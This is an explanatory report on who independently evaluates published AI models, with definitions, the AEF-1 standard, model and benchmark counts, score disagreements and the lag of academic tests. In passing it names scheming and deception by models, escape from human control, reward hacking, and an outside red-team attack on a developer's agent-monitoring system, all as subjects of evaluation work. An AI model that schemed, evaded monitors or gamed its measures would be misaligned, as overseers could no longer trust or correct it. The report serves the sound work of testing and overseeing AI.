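# Who independently evaluates published AI models, and how far evaluation capacity keeps pace

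## What counts as an independent evaluation, and who carries them out

Independent evaluation of AI models is testing by people who are not controlled by the companies that built the models. Developers also test their own models and publish some of the results. Outside tests let governments, customers and researchers check those results and look for problems that the developer missed or left out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, writes that few outside organisations can rigorously and securely assess the most capable models. New models keep coming out, so it is an open question how far the testers can keep up.

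A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A developer releases a model by letting the public use it. With most of the strongest models, users send text to the developer's servers through an app or a programming interface (an API), and the developer keeps the parameters secret. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One brand name often covers several versions, which complicates testing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators need to review their findings whenever the developer releases an updated version. On that view, a model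 that the developer updates after an outside evaluation is partly untested.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or could be made to do. A model may refuse every direct request for help with a nerve agent but still provide that help to a user who finds a way around its refusals. Evaluators therefore test models in different forms. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises testers of a finished product to access it as its users would. That is not enough when testing for dangerous capabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that two nonprofit evaluators, METR and SecureBio, have worked with model variants that lack the usual refusals and guardrails.

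The evaluator writes or borrows a set of tasks, gives them to the model with instructions and perhaps some tools, and scores the output. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so models can be compared. In an agentic benchmark, the model takes many steps with tools to finish each task. Much of this work is automated. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, defines an automated evaluation as one in which no human directly judges the individual answers. Another language model often does the scoring. Better tools or more attempts usually raise a model's score, so two honest teams can get different scores for the same model.

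### One model, three tests

Suppose that a company, Calder, is about to release a model, Calder 4, and people want to know how well it can break into computer networks. (The company, the model and the numbers are invented.)

Calder's own staff test the model first. They write 100 hacking tasks, the model solves 30, and Calder reports the result in its system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. This is a first-party evaluation. The staff know the model better than anyone else and can look inside it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it, and the company decides which results go into the card.

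Calder then pays a security firm to spend ten days testing the model before release. The firm has black-box access, so it can only send inputs and read outputs. The model solves 38 of the firm's own 100 tasks. The contract lets Calder approve the text, and two sentences from the firm's forty-page report appear in the system card. This is a third-party evaluation because an outside body ran it. It may have been excellent, but nobody outside the two companies can tell.

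An independent evaluation is a third-party evaluation in which the developer does not control the methods, the conclusions or the publication. For example, after Calder 4 is released, a nonprofit with its own money buys ordinary access and works on the model for two months. Its engineers build better tools for the model, which now solves 55 out of 100 tasks. The nonprofit publishes its methods, scores and doubts without asking Calder. The results come late, because anyone who wanted to use Calder 4 for hacking has already had two months to do so.

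Payment alone does not determine whether an evaluation is independent. The security firm's test would have been independent in this sense if the firm had been free to choose its methods and publish what it found, although a reader might still wonder whether it hoped for another contract. A nonprofit that takes no money but needs Calder's permission to publish would not meet the definition.

In practice, evaluations are often only partly independent. Developers could have their models tested by Scale AI, a data company that became an outside tester for the US government's AI institute, and then choose whether to share the results with the government, according to Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*. OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors include time before publication to fix what the assessors find, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what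 safety assessors should test*. If nobody sets a limit on that time, the delay can effectively block publication.

Some arrangements protect the tester's methods from the developer. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that involved MLCommons, which runs the safety benchmark AILuminate, and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers. Google DeepMind staff wrote that in this pilot Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts, so it cannot train a model on them. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues used a computer simulation of developers, testers and customers to study the effect of hiding a benchmark's contents. Hiding them brought the benchmark's scores closer to user satisfaction in most cases but further from it in a few. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test on real markets.

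Kalkar and colleagues write that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer invites or pays for them, and that either way the developer sets the terms. This seems too sweeping for the nonprofit in the example, which needed only a credit card to get access. It fits pre-deployment testing (testing before a model's public release) much better, because at that stage outsiders can't test a model unless the developer gives them access.

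### The minimum conditions in AEF-1

Evaluators have tried to write down what they need. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations, and Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to its public launch in San Diego, promised a new standard along with it. The standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, whose first version dates from December 2025. It applies to a single evaluation, so the same organisation can meet it in one project and miss it in the next. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its conditions:

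- **Access.** The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internals.
- **Resources.** There is enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Freedom of analysis.** The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results.
- **Openness about methods.** The evaluator explains how it did the work.

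Dave and colleagues mention that the standard also covers contingent compensation (pay that depends on the outcome) and recusal (the duty to stand aside when there is a conflict of interest).

The security firm in the example would fail the criterion on freedom of analysis, and perhaps the one on time. The nonprofit does better, though it has no deeper access than any customer.

Adan and colleagues think these conditions are incomplete because they presuppose an evaluator that already has enough access to do the work. Their own definition of independence also requires that the evaluator be able to run and repeat its tests, and that its institution last long enough to continue testing. They looked at eight evaluations in which African researchers took part as evaluators, and found none that documented all of AEF-1's conditions for those researchers. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere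 would. Very few evaluations would count as independent if they had to meet all these requirements, so the simpler test of who controls methods, conclusions and publication is more practical for comparing bodies.

### What developers want outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum approaches the subject from the developers' side and assigns outside assessment three functions.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun the developer's tests, especially when a result is surprising or close to a danger threshold. An assessor may also review the tests' design, asking for instance whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. Or the assessor may read the developer's whole argument, from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe, and look for weak steps. The Forum acknowledges that a design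 review cannot catch mistakes in running the test, and that documents describe a system as its makers intended it, which may not be how it works.

Robustness means testing the developer's claims with other methods that the assessor chooses. It includes adversarial testing, in which people try to get past a model's safeguards with techniques a malicious user might use. Supplementation means lending the developer specialists or extra staff, for example where it lacks experts in a field such as biological weapons.

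The functions require very different degrees of independence. Robustness work makes little sense without it. A confirming assessor works within the developer's framework but must be free to say that the framework is bad. Supplementation is closer to contract labour, and when a developer thanks an outside expert group in a system card, the group may have done only this kind of work.

None of this amounts to an audit, which is an outside check of a developer's claims, practices or safeguards and covers more than a test of one model. People confuse the two. METR had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and readers took it for an auditor. METR replied in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not audited either model and that the work had been "informal pilots".

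### The kinds of evaluator

**Government institutes.** The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In an early account of its priorities, it listed misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on people and society such as manipulation, and systems that act on their own. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. CAISI concentrates on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It also writes guidance, including draft best practices for automated benchmark tests (CAISI, 2026).

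Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership does not mean that a body can test a frontier model alone. Adan and colleagues examined the network's three published joint tests and found that the institutes in charge of each exercise also ran the models. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, which were scored with the lead institutes' instruments. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger part.

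**Nonprofits.** METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI systems can carry out long tasks alone and escape human control. Most of its funding comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. Adan and colleagues' coding rules give an evaluator that relies on a provider's credits only partial control of its infrastructure, since the provider can withdraw them. Transluce, a laboratory in San Francisco, builds automated tools for examining models. Its *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* lists sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users), self-harm and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) among its subjects. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster.

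Critics of these groups worry about social and intellectual ties as well as money. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk. Without singling out a movement, Kalkar and colleagues make the related point that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, so they may also share blind spots that rules about payment would not fix.

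**Companies.** Apollo Research tests for deception and scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from its users. Irregular tests hacking ability and defences against it. Artificial Analysis benchmarks many models and publishes the scores alongside price and speed. Large consultancies are also entering the field. Kalkar and colleagues note that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture on an evaluation practice. Legal form is weak evidence of independence, since a company can be strict and a nonprofit compliant. Who else buys a company's services and what its contracts allow it to publish are better evidence.

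**University groups.** HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, runs many models through the same tests and reports several measures for each, whereas a typical benchmark reports one. Other academic teams cover areas that commercial testers tend to neglect. Adan and colleagues report that AfroBench, a project of the African research community Masakhane, tested models in 64 African languages using time-limited computing credits from two providers.

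**Public leaderboards.** Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began as a university project and is now a company. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. The ranking is a useful measure of which answers people prefer, but it doesn't measure whether a model could help someone attack a power station.

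### Coverage, timeliness and depth

Whether these bodies keep pace with releases depends on whether one means coverage, timeliness or depth. Coverage is the share of released models that have at least one independent evaluation of a stated kind. The kind must be stated because a model with only an Arena ranking is covered if any ranking counts, but not if the question is about biological weapons. Timeliness is how soon the result arrives, and especially whether it arrives before the release. Depth is how thoroughly the evaluator tested the model, which depends on the number of tasks and attempts, the evaluator's access, and the effort made to draw out the model's full ability.

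An evaluator can be fast without being thorough, or thorough without having access to models before release. Arena and Artificial Analysis get to many models quickly, but neither spends weeks trying to break one. METR does nearly the opposite. Between March and June 2026 it published, among other work, close studies of two developers. These included a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews of two Anthropic risk reports, and the results of a three-week attack by one staff member on part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The attack was an early case of work by an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access like that of its staff. AfroBench tested in depth an area that hardly anyone else had tried. But neither it nor the four other African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues examined documents any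 access to models before release, so their results could not affect the decision to release.

Timeliness and depth also conflict within a single test, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains. A short testing window suits the developer's release date, but it leaves the evaluator too little time to design good tests or get the best performance out of the model, so confidence in the result is low. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. The longer window may delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model during those weeks, so that the evaluator finishes a careful study of a version that is never released.

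Evaluation capacity is the staff, money, computing power, access and tests available for independent evaluation. A team with more staff or money can test more models or test the same ones more thoroughly. But if a developer gives access to a model for only ten days, the team can't run experiments that take longer than that, however many people it has.

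## Counts of released models and of outside results

Coverage is the share of released models that have been independently evaluated. It is hard to measure because the number of released models can be three million or fewer than a hundred, depending on what counts as a model.

### How many models there are

The largest count of released models comes from Hugging Face, a website (also called the Hub) where anyone can publish an open-weight model for others to download. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives the total as over 3 million. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year report, gives a more exact count of 2.96 million model repositories (folders that each hold one model's files), up from 2.43 million. Growth has sped up. According to AI World, the first million took more than 1,000 days to accumulate after tracking began in March 2022, and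 the second million took 335.

Not all of these models need an outside evaluation. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of them have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Many repositories hold variants of an existing model that someone has trained a little further or compressed to run on a cheaper machine. Constellation Research quotes the mid-year report's count of 151,448 repositories derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. People added about 180 to 210 more every day in the first seven months of 2026.

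A compressed copy usually behaves much like the original, so testing both would waste effort. But excluding every variant would go too far, because further training can remove a model's refusals, and a safety tester would want to test those variants.

Download counts are also an imperfect filter. No model published in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded, and thirteen of those 25 date from 2022. One of the leaders, with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into numbers for search software. Hugging Face (2026) pointed out in its spring report that automated systems inflate the figures for small models. The Hub doesn't host closed models, so its download counts leave out most of the strongest models.

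*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public test results for 5,816 models. The table divides that number by three counts from the Hub, and the result depends heavily on which count is used.

| What counts as a model | Number | Share covered by 5,816 models |
|---|---|---|
| Every repository | 2.96 million | 0.2% |
| Repositories with at least 200 downloads | about 426,000 | 1.4% |
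| Repositories that make up 99.2% of downloads | about 44,000 | 13% |

The share in the last row is 67 times the share in the first, even though no more tests were run. These shares overstate outside testing because the 5,816 models include closed ones that the Hub doesn't host and some whose only results come from their own developer.

Curated lists leave out most of the variants. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists 186 releases between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025, 74 of them in 2024. It counts several sizes of a model launched together as one release, and a new version as a separate release if it had its own launch documents. OpenAI accounts for 17 of the 186, Google for 15 and Anthropic for 9. The pace may have picked up since then. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable open-weight releases on the Hub between 16 June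 and 14 July 2026, which would make about 190 in a year. That count depends on the compiler's judgment of which releases are notable.

System cards give a rough count of released frontier models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 75 public system cards. That total leaves out developers that don't publish any.

Which count to use depends on its purpose. A government institute concerned about biological weapons can use the list of frontier releases, which is short enough that every model on it could get some outside testing. The difficulties there are access, time and depth. A hospital that wants a small open model to run on its own computers has to choose from the tens of thousands that people download, most of which probably have no outside results.

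### The grid of models and benchmarks

*Evaluation Cards* is the most complete attempt covered here to measure what the public record contains. It is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on how to evaluate AI. The coalition's software converts results from common testing programs, copies scores from leaderboards and accepts contributions from anyone. It then matches model names, because different sources may call the same model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". In June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. The coalition leaves missing scores blank and never estimates them, according to *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* on the project's website.

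The collection covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which makes 3,693,160 possible model-benchmark pairs. Results exist for 49,865 of these pairs, or 1.35%. The average model has results on between eight and nine benchmarks, though OpenAI's GPT-5 has results on 118. MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects, has results for 401 models, while the average benchmark has them for 79.

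Many cells in the grid pair a model with a benchmark that nobody needs to run on it, such as a text-only model with questions about images, or a model from 2023 with a test that researchers wrote because newer models had mastered the old ones. The 1.35% is therefore not a measure of neglect. If only 50 benchmarks were relevant to each model, the grid would have 290,800 useful cells, and up to 17% of them would be full. But there is no agreed number of relevant benchmarks per model, so the grid can't give a rate of coverage.

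The study's best-known figure is that only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs. That party is often a third party, so the figure is not the share of pairs for which only the developer has reported a result. Third parties produced 186 of the 213 results for GPT-5, or 87%. Of the 401 models with results on MMLU-Pro, 383 have results only from third parties, six only from their developer, and twelve from both.

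Developers are the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The safety figure is less reassuring than it looks, partly because Reuel and colleagues applied the safety label only to benchmarks that explicitly test harm avoidance, toxicity or resistance to attack. They had a language model assign the labels from the benchmarks' names, then checked the list by hand. A collection of public results will also miss many tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because these often involve secret questions and unpublished scores.

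The study gives good evidence that cross-checking is rare, but hardly any that outside testing is rare. The most valuable kind of cross-check is an outsider repeating a test whose result the developer has already published. Reuel and colleagues could compare only 180 pairs of developer and outside results on the same benchmark and model, about 0.4% of the total.

The outsiders' share is probably also too high. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and academic testing programs, and outsiders do most of that work. A score in a system card enters the collection only if somebody adds it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is not a census and that the results they missed probably differ from the ones they have. The label "third-party" also doesn't show that an evaluation was independent, since the collection doesn't record who controlled each evaluation.

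### When several organisations report a score

Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. They counted a disagreement when the highest and lowest reported scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, which is five points on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. The scores disagreed in 94 cases, or 52%.

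The paper also reports that scores disagreed on at least one metric in only 7.2% of the about 900 pairs with several reporting parties. This figure is apparently so much lower than the 52% because most of those pairs don't have two scores on the same metric to compare. The 52% is therefore the better guide to how often scores disagree when they can be compared, though it rests on few cases.

Some of the differences are large. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. For Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, Hugging Face reported 20.9% on MMLU-Pro and the testing group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. However, Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones. Reuel and colleagues also warn that their name-matching can merge different benchmarks, which would create false disagreements.

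Some of the 94 disagreements are probably also due to chance. The 5% threshold is the same however many questions a benchmark has, and on a test with 30 questions, two lucky answers raise the score by almost seven points. Other disagreements must come from differences in set-up, such as the tools the model had or the number of attempts.

Evaluators almost never publish the settings that would let a reader work out which explanation applies. Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic settings, temperature and the token limit. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the token limit caps the length of its answer. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The token limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. For agentic benchmarks, they also looked for an evaluation plan and the limits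 on what the model could do, and both were always missing.

The list of basic settings is a low bar, since it leaves out the random seed and the hardware, which somebody repeating a test exactly might also need. Even so, on the 180 pairs that both had reported, third parties supplied only 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none.

The study's headline figure for documentation also deserves less weight. The median benchmark has 10.7% of its documentation filled in, or three fields out of 28. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching description in the database that supplies most of those fields. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a match are 93% complete and the others 11%. The low median therefore mainly reflects gaps in that database, and the benchmarks may be well documented elsewhere.

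### Developers and outsiders on social impact

The study that supplied the list of 186 releases compares developers with outsiders more directly. Reuel and colleagues chose seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. For each release, they collected what the developer published at launch. They then searched for later sources and found 248. Third parties wrote 211 of these and developers wrote 17. In the remaining 20, a developer reported on both its own models and other companies'.

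Sixteen volunteers scored the reports on each topic from 0 to 3:

- **0:** the report contains no evaluation of the topic.
- **1:** it mentions one vaguely, for example by saying that the developer checks for bias.
- **2:** it gives concrete results but says too little about the method.
- **3:** it describes the method well enough for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context.

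For the two cost topics, the volunteers also gave a 1 for technical details, such as the type of chip, that would let a reader estimate the cost. When two volunteers scored the same item separately, they gave it the same score 85% of the time. The average score was 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for third parties.

A good part of this wide gap comes from how the data was constructed. Every release report was scored on all seven topics, which makes 186 × 7 = 1,302 scores, and 873 of them are zeros. Third-party sources were scored only on the topics they covered, so an outside paper about bias received no zeros for the other six topics, and a third-party source could hardly score below 1.

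When zero scores are excluded using the study's summary tables, developers average about 1.8, and their gap with third parties narrows from 1.9 points to just over 0.8. More than half of the original gap therefore reflects topics on which developers published nothing at launch.

Selection may explain some of the rest. Reuel and colleagues included only peer-reviewed outside papers, and peer reviewers tend to insist on a description of the method. The developers' material includes blog posts and press releases. In the paper's regression, which adjusts for the type of organisation, the openness of the model and the year, developers are still far behind on six of the seven topics. (The seventh, labour, has no third-party results to compare.) But the regression uses the same data, including the zeros, so it can't show whether outsiders describe their tests more carefully.

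The average should include the zeros if it measures what a customer can learn on launch day, because a customer who looks for evidence about bias and finds none has learned nothing. Comparing the quality of developers' and outsiders' reports requires either removing the developers' zeros or giving outsiders zeros as well. The paper's appendix allows the second approach, because it averages the outside results for each developer over all seven topics and counts an empty topic as zero. The table shows six developers, including BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, and the Israeli company Lightricks.

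| Developer | Average of its own release reports | Average of outside results, with empty topics as zero | Number of outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 2.11 | 242 |
| Alibaba | 0.33 | 1.94 | 216 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 1.66 | 184 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 1.52 | 66 |
| BAAI | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Lightricks | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |

Outsiders' scores remain clearly higher than those of the well-known developers, and are level with those of BAAI and Lightricks. This comparison still slightly favours outsiders, because one good paper on any Google model counts as covering the topic for all of Google's models, while Google's own score is an average over its releases. But it supports a more limited version of the study's conclusion, that outsiders add a great deal of information about popular models and very little about obscure ones.

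The last column shows how concentrated outside attention is. Across the whole study, American models received the most, followed by Chinese models. Reuel and colleagues think popularity is the main reason. They concede that their selection method favoured visible models, which makes it hard to tell how little attention models further down the list receive. Models outside the list of 186 presumably receive even less.

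Third-party evaluations also concentrate on a few subjects. About half of all third-party scores (1,388 of 2,719) concern sensitive content, and none concern the labour behind the data. More outside testing would not fill this gap, because only the developer knows what it paid its data workers or how much electricity a training run used. Only 8% of release reports mention data and moderation labour.

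The study does not cover the dangers that government institutes spend most of their time on. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint evaluations with bodies such as UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because those evaluations deal with other subjects, including biosecurity.

### Falling detail, and what insiders say about it

Developers' reports have become less thorough. The average over all seven topics fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then partly recovered to 0.66 in the next quarter. These averages are noisy, since the 2022 figure is based on four releases. They can also fall because new companies that publish little enter the market.

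Comparisons within one company avoid that second problem. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Reporting on environmental costs fell furthest, from an average of 2.25 in that quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, although companies evidently know how to produce these figures, having done so before.

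Some information about a model comes out only after its release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without an accompanying report, for example, and the model's fairness results came out a year and a half later, long after many customers had chosen which model to use.

The researchers interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 to find out why reporting had declined. The main text describes them all as representatives of model developers, but the appendix lists five people from companies, two from nonprofits, two from universities and one from a civil society organisation. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said the company played down bias in the current political climate. Another thought companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Several said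 sensitive content gets more attention because a toxic answer can embarrass the company and its customers.

Some explanations were practical. Interviewees complained that good tests don't exist for most of these topics, that inventing them takes a very long time, and that their organisations lacked the staff. One pointed out that some computing providers won't reveal where a data centre is, which makes it hard to convert electricity use into emissions.

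These accounts are plausible and fit the pattern in the counts, but they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, and seven of the ten were in the United States. The interview guide also called for showing them the charts of reporting trends before asking for an explanation, and people can usually think of a reason for a decline they have just been shown.

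### Who ran the tests in frontier system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in the 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, about seven per card, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so had some outside involvement. They average roughly two per card, though many cards may have none.

This seems to contradict *Evaluation Cards*, where third parties produced 87% of the results for GPT-5. Both can be right because they draw on different sources. A system card is published at launch, and the developer decides what goes into it. A public collection of results keeps growing for months afterwards, with scores from leaderboards and from academics who bought ordinary access. Counting only what appears in system cards can therefore make outside evaluation look marginal even when outsiders produce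 most of the public results.

System cards are the better source on the decision to release a model, since a score that arrives three months later can't influence it. But a card may omit an outsider's pre-launch test or reduce a long investigation to a line. The researchers also warn that they could map only what evaluators and funders disclose.

The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which surveys the field more generally, likewise describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio, and a small number of government agencies.

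Relying on a small group of evaluators has some advantages, because an evaluator that has tested three companies' models can compare them and doesn't have to learn the work from scratch each time. But it also creates a bottleneck. If SecureBio were busy or short of money in a month with several launches, more than one developer might have to go without its biological tests, and a replacement would need both the expertise and the developers' trust.

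Funding also comes repeatedly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders, and the researchers found it more concentrated than random allocation would produce. In some cases the funder is a developer whose models the evaluator helps to test, which is a conflict of interest. Even without such conflicts, evaluators that share a funder are not fully separate sources of capacity, because a change in one foundation's priorities could affect several of them in the same year.

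*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) compares a Stanford database of models with a registry of benchmarks. More countries and organisations now build models than before, but three countries produce 83% of the benchmarks. The estimated influence of individual benchmarks is also unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89 on a scale from 0 (all benchmarks have equal influence) to 1 (one benchmark has all of it).

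In the simulation, the concentration fell when more new benchmarks arrived, although a rapid inflow could make coordination harder for a while. This is a trade-off for anyone trying to increase cross-checking, because if every organisation invents its own test, there will be more outside results but fewer comparable ones.

### Numbers without quality

A count gives every result the same weight. In the invented example of Calder 4, the company's staff, the security firm and the nonprofit would each add one result, and so would a student who ran an old multiple-choice test overnight, even though the nonprofit worked on the model for two months. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring system would add nothing to the grid of models and benchmarks, because it didn't produce a benchmark score.

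The scores from 0 to 3 don't solve this problem, because Reuel and colleagues used them to measure how fully a report describes an evaluation. They say they did not judge whether the evaluation was sound. A badly designed test of bias gets a 3 if its designers describe it well. The documentation scores in *Evaluation Cards* have the same limitation. Reuel and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which developers present a complete card as proof of a good evaluation.

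Cross-checking does not catch errors that both organisations share. If two organisations run a benchmark with the same mistakes in its answer key, they will report the same wrong score. If the model saw the questions during training, both will overestimate its ability. In either case, the matching results would count in the data as agreement between independent sources.

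## Surveys of the research literature: late studies and untested medical models

Much outside testing appears in academic papers. Researchers give a model patient cases, legal questions or programming problems and publish its scores, often months later, when the developer may already have released a better model. Surveys of these papers can measure timeliness, because most papers name the model and all have a publication date. Medicine also has an older literature on simpler prediction models, and statisticians have long counted how many of those models have been tested on new patients.

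### The distance to the best available model

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models. They used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 112,303 records and pick out 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task. For 12,668 of these papers, they could work out how far the tested model was behind the best one available.

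They measured the distance with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number for general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI built it from nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Averaging the scores would be misleading, because different models have taken different tests and some tests are harder. The index instead uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

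expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI uses the known scores to jointly estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are neither very high nor very low.

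Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. The effect of a ten-point gain on a model's expected score depends on the benchmark's slope. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Moving from 140 to 150 points raises a model's expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

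Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can score low despite being very good in its own field, and that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. The first problem hardly affects this survey, since the main model was specialised in only eleven of the 12,668 papers.

Gringras and Salahshoor calculate a paper's gap by subtracting the index score of the strongest model it tested from the score of the best model available on the day of the test. When a paper doesn't give the test date, as most don't, they assume the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. For a paper published on 1 July 2025, the assumed date is 2 January 2025. If the best model available that day scored 140 and the paper's best model scored 128, the gap is 12 points.

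The median gap is 10.45 points, and the middle half of papers have gaps between 1.12 and 16.72 points. About 17% of papers have no gap. The gap grows by 4.07 points a year because tested models are improving more slowly than the best available model, which gained about 12.5 points a year over the same period. At that rate, 10.45 points is about ten months of progress.

The median gap is close to the one between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are 9.92 points apart. A more recent pair with a similar gap is GPT-5, which scored 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 160 in June 2026 according to the news site ProPakistani. Taking a typical paper as a guide to the best current AI is roughly the same mistake as judging GPT-5.5 Pro by GPT-5's results.

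### How much depends on the missing dates

Only 18.4% of the full texts that the researchers could process state when the test took place. In the 746 papers with a stated date and the other data needed, the median gap is 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress, which is a third of the headline figure.

One likely reason is that 180 days is too short for journal papers. That is roughly the median time from submission to publication, but researchers run their tests before they submit. If the assumed test date is too late, the survey compares the tested model with rivals that didn't exist at the time of the test. The result is very sensitive to the number of days assumed.

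| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (points) | Growth per year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

Assuming one year gives almost the same median as the papers with stated dates. This is suggestive, but the two groups also differ in other ways. The available full texts are disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and even with the 180-day assumption, papers from 2024 have a median gap of only 2.21 points, compared with 14.01 points for later papers. Medical papers also state the date far more often than coding papers. To isolate the error, one could apply the 180-day rule to the 746 papers with stated dates and compare the results with their real gaps.

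The assumed 180 days is probably too long for preprints, since researchers can post a paper on arXiv soon after finishing it. The median gap is 2.91 points for arXiv papers and 12.63 for journal articles, but using 180 days for both exaggerates the difference.

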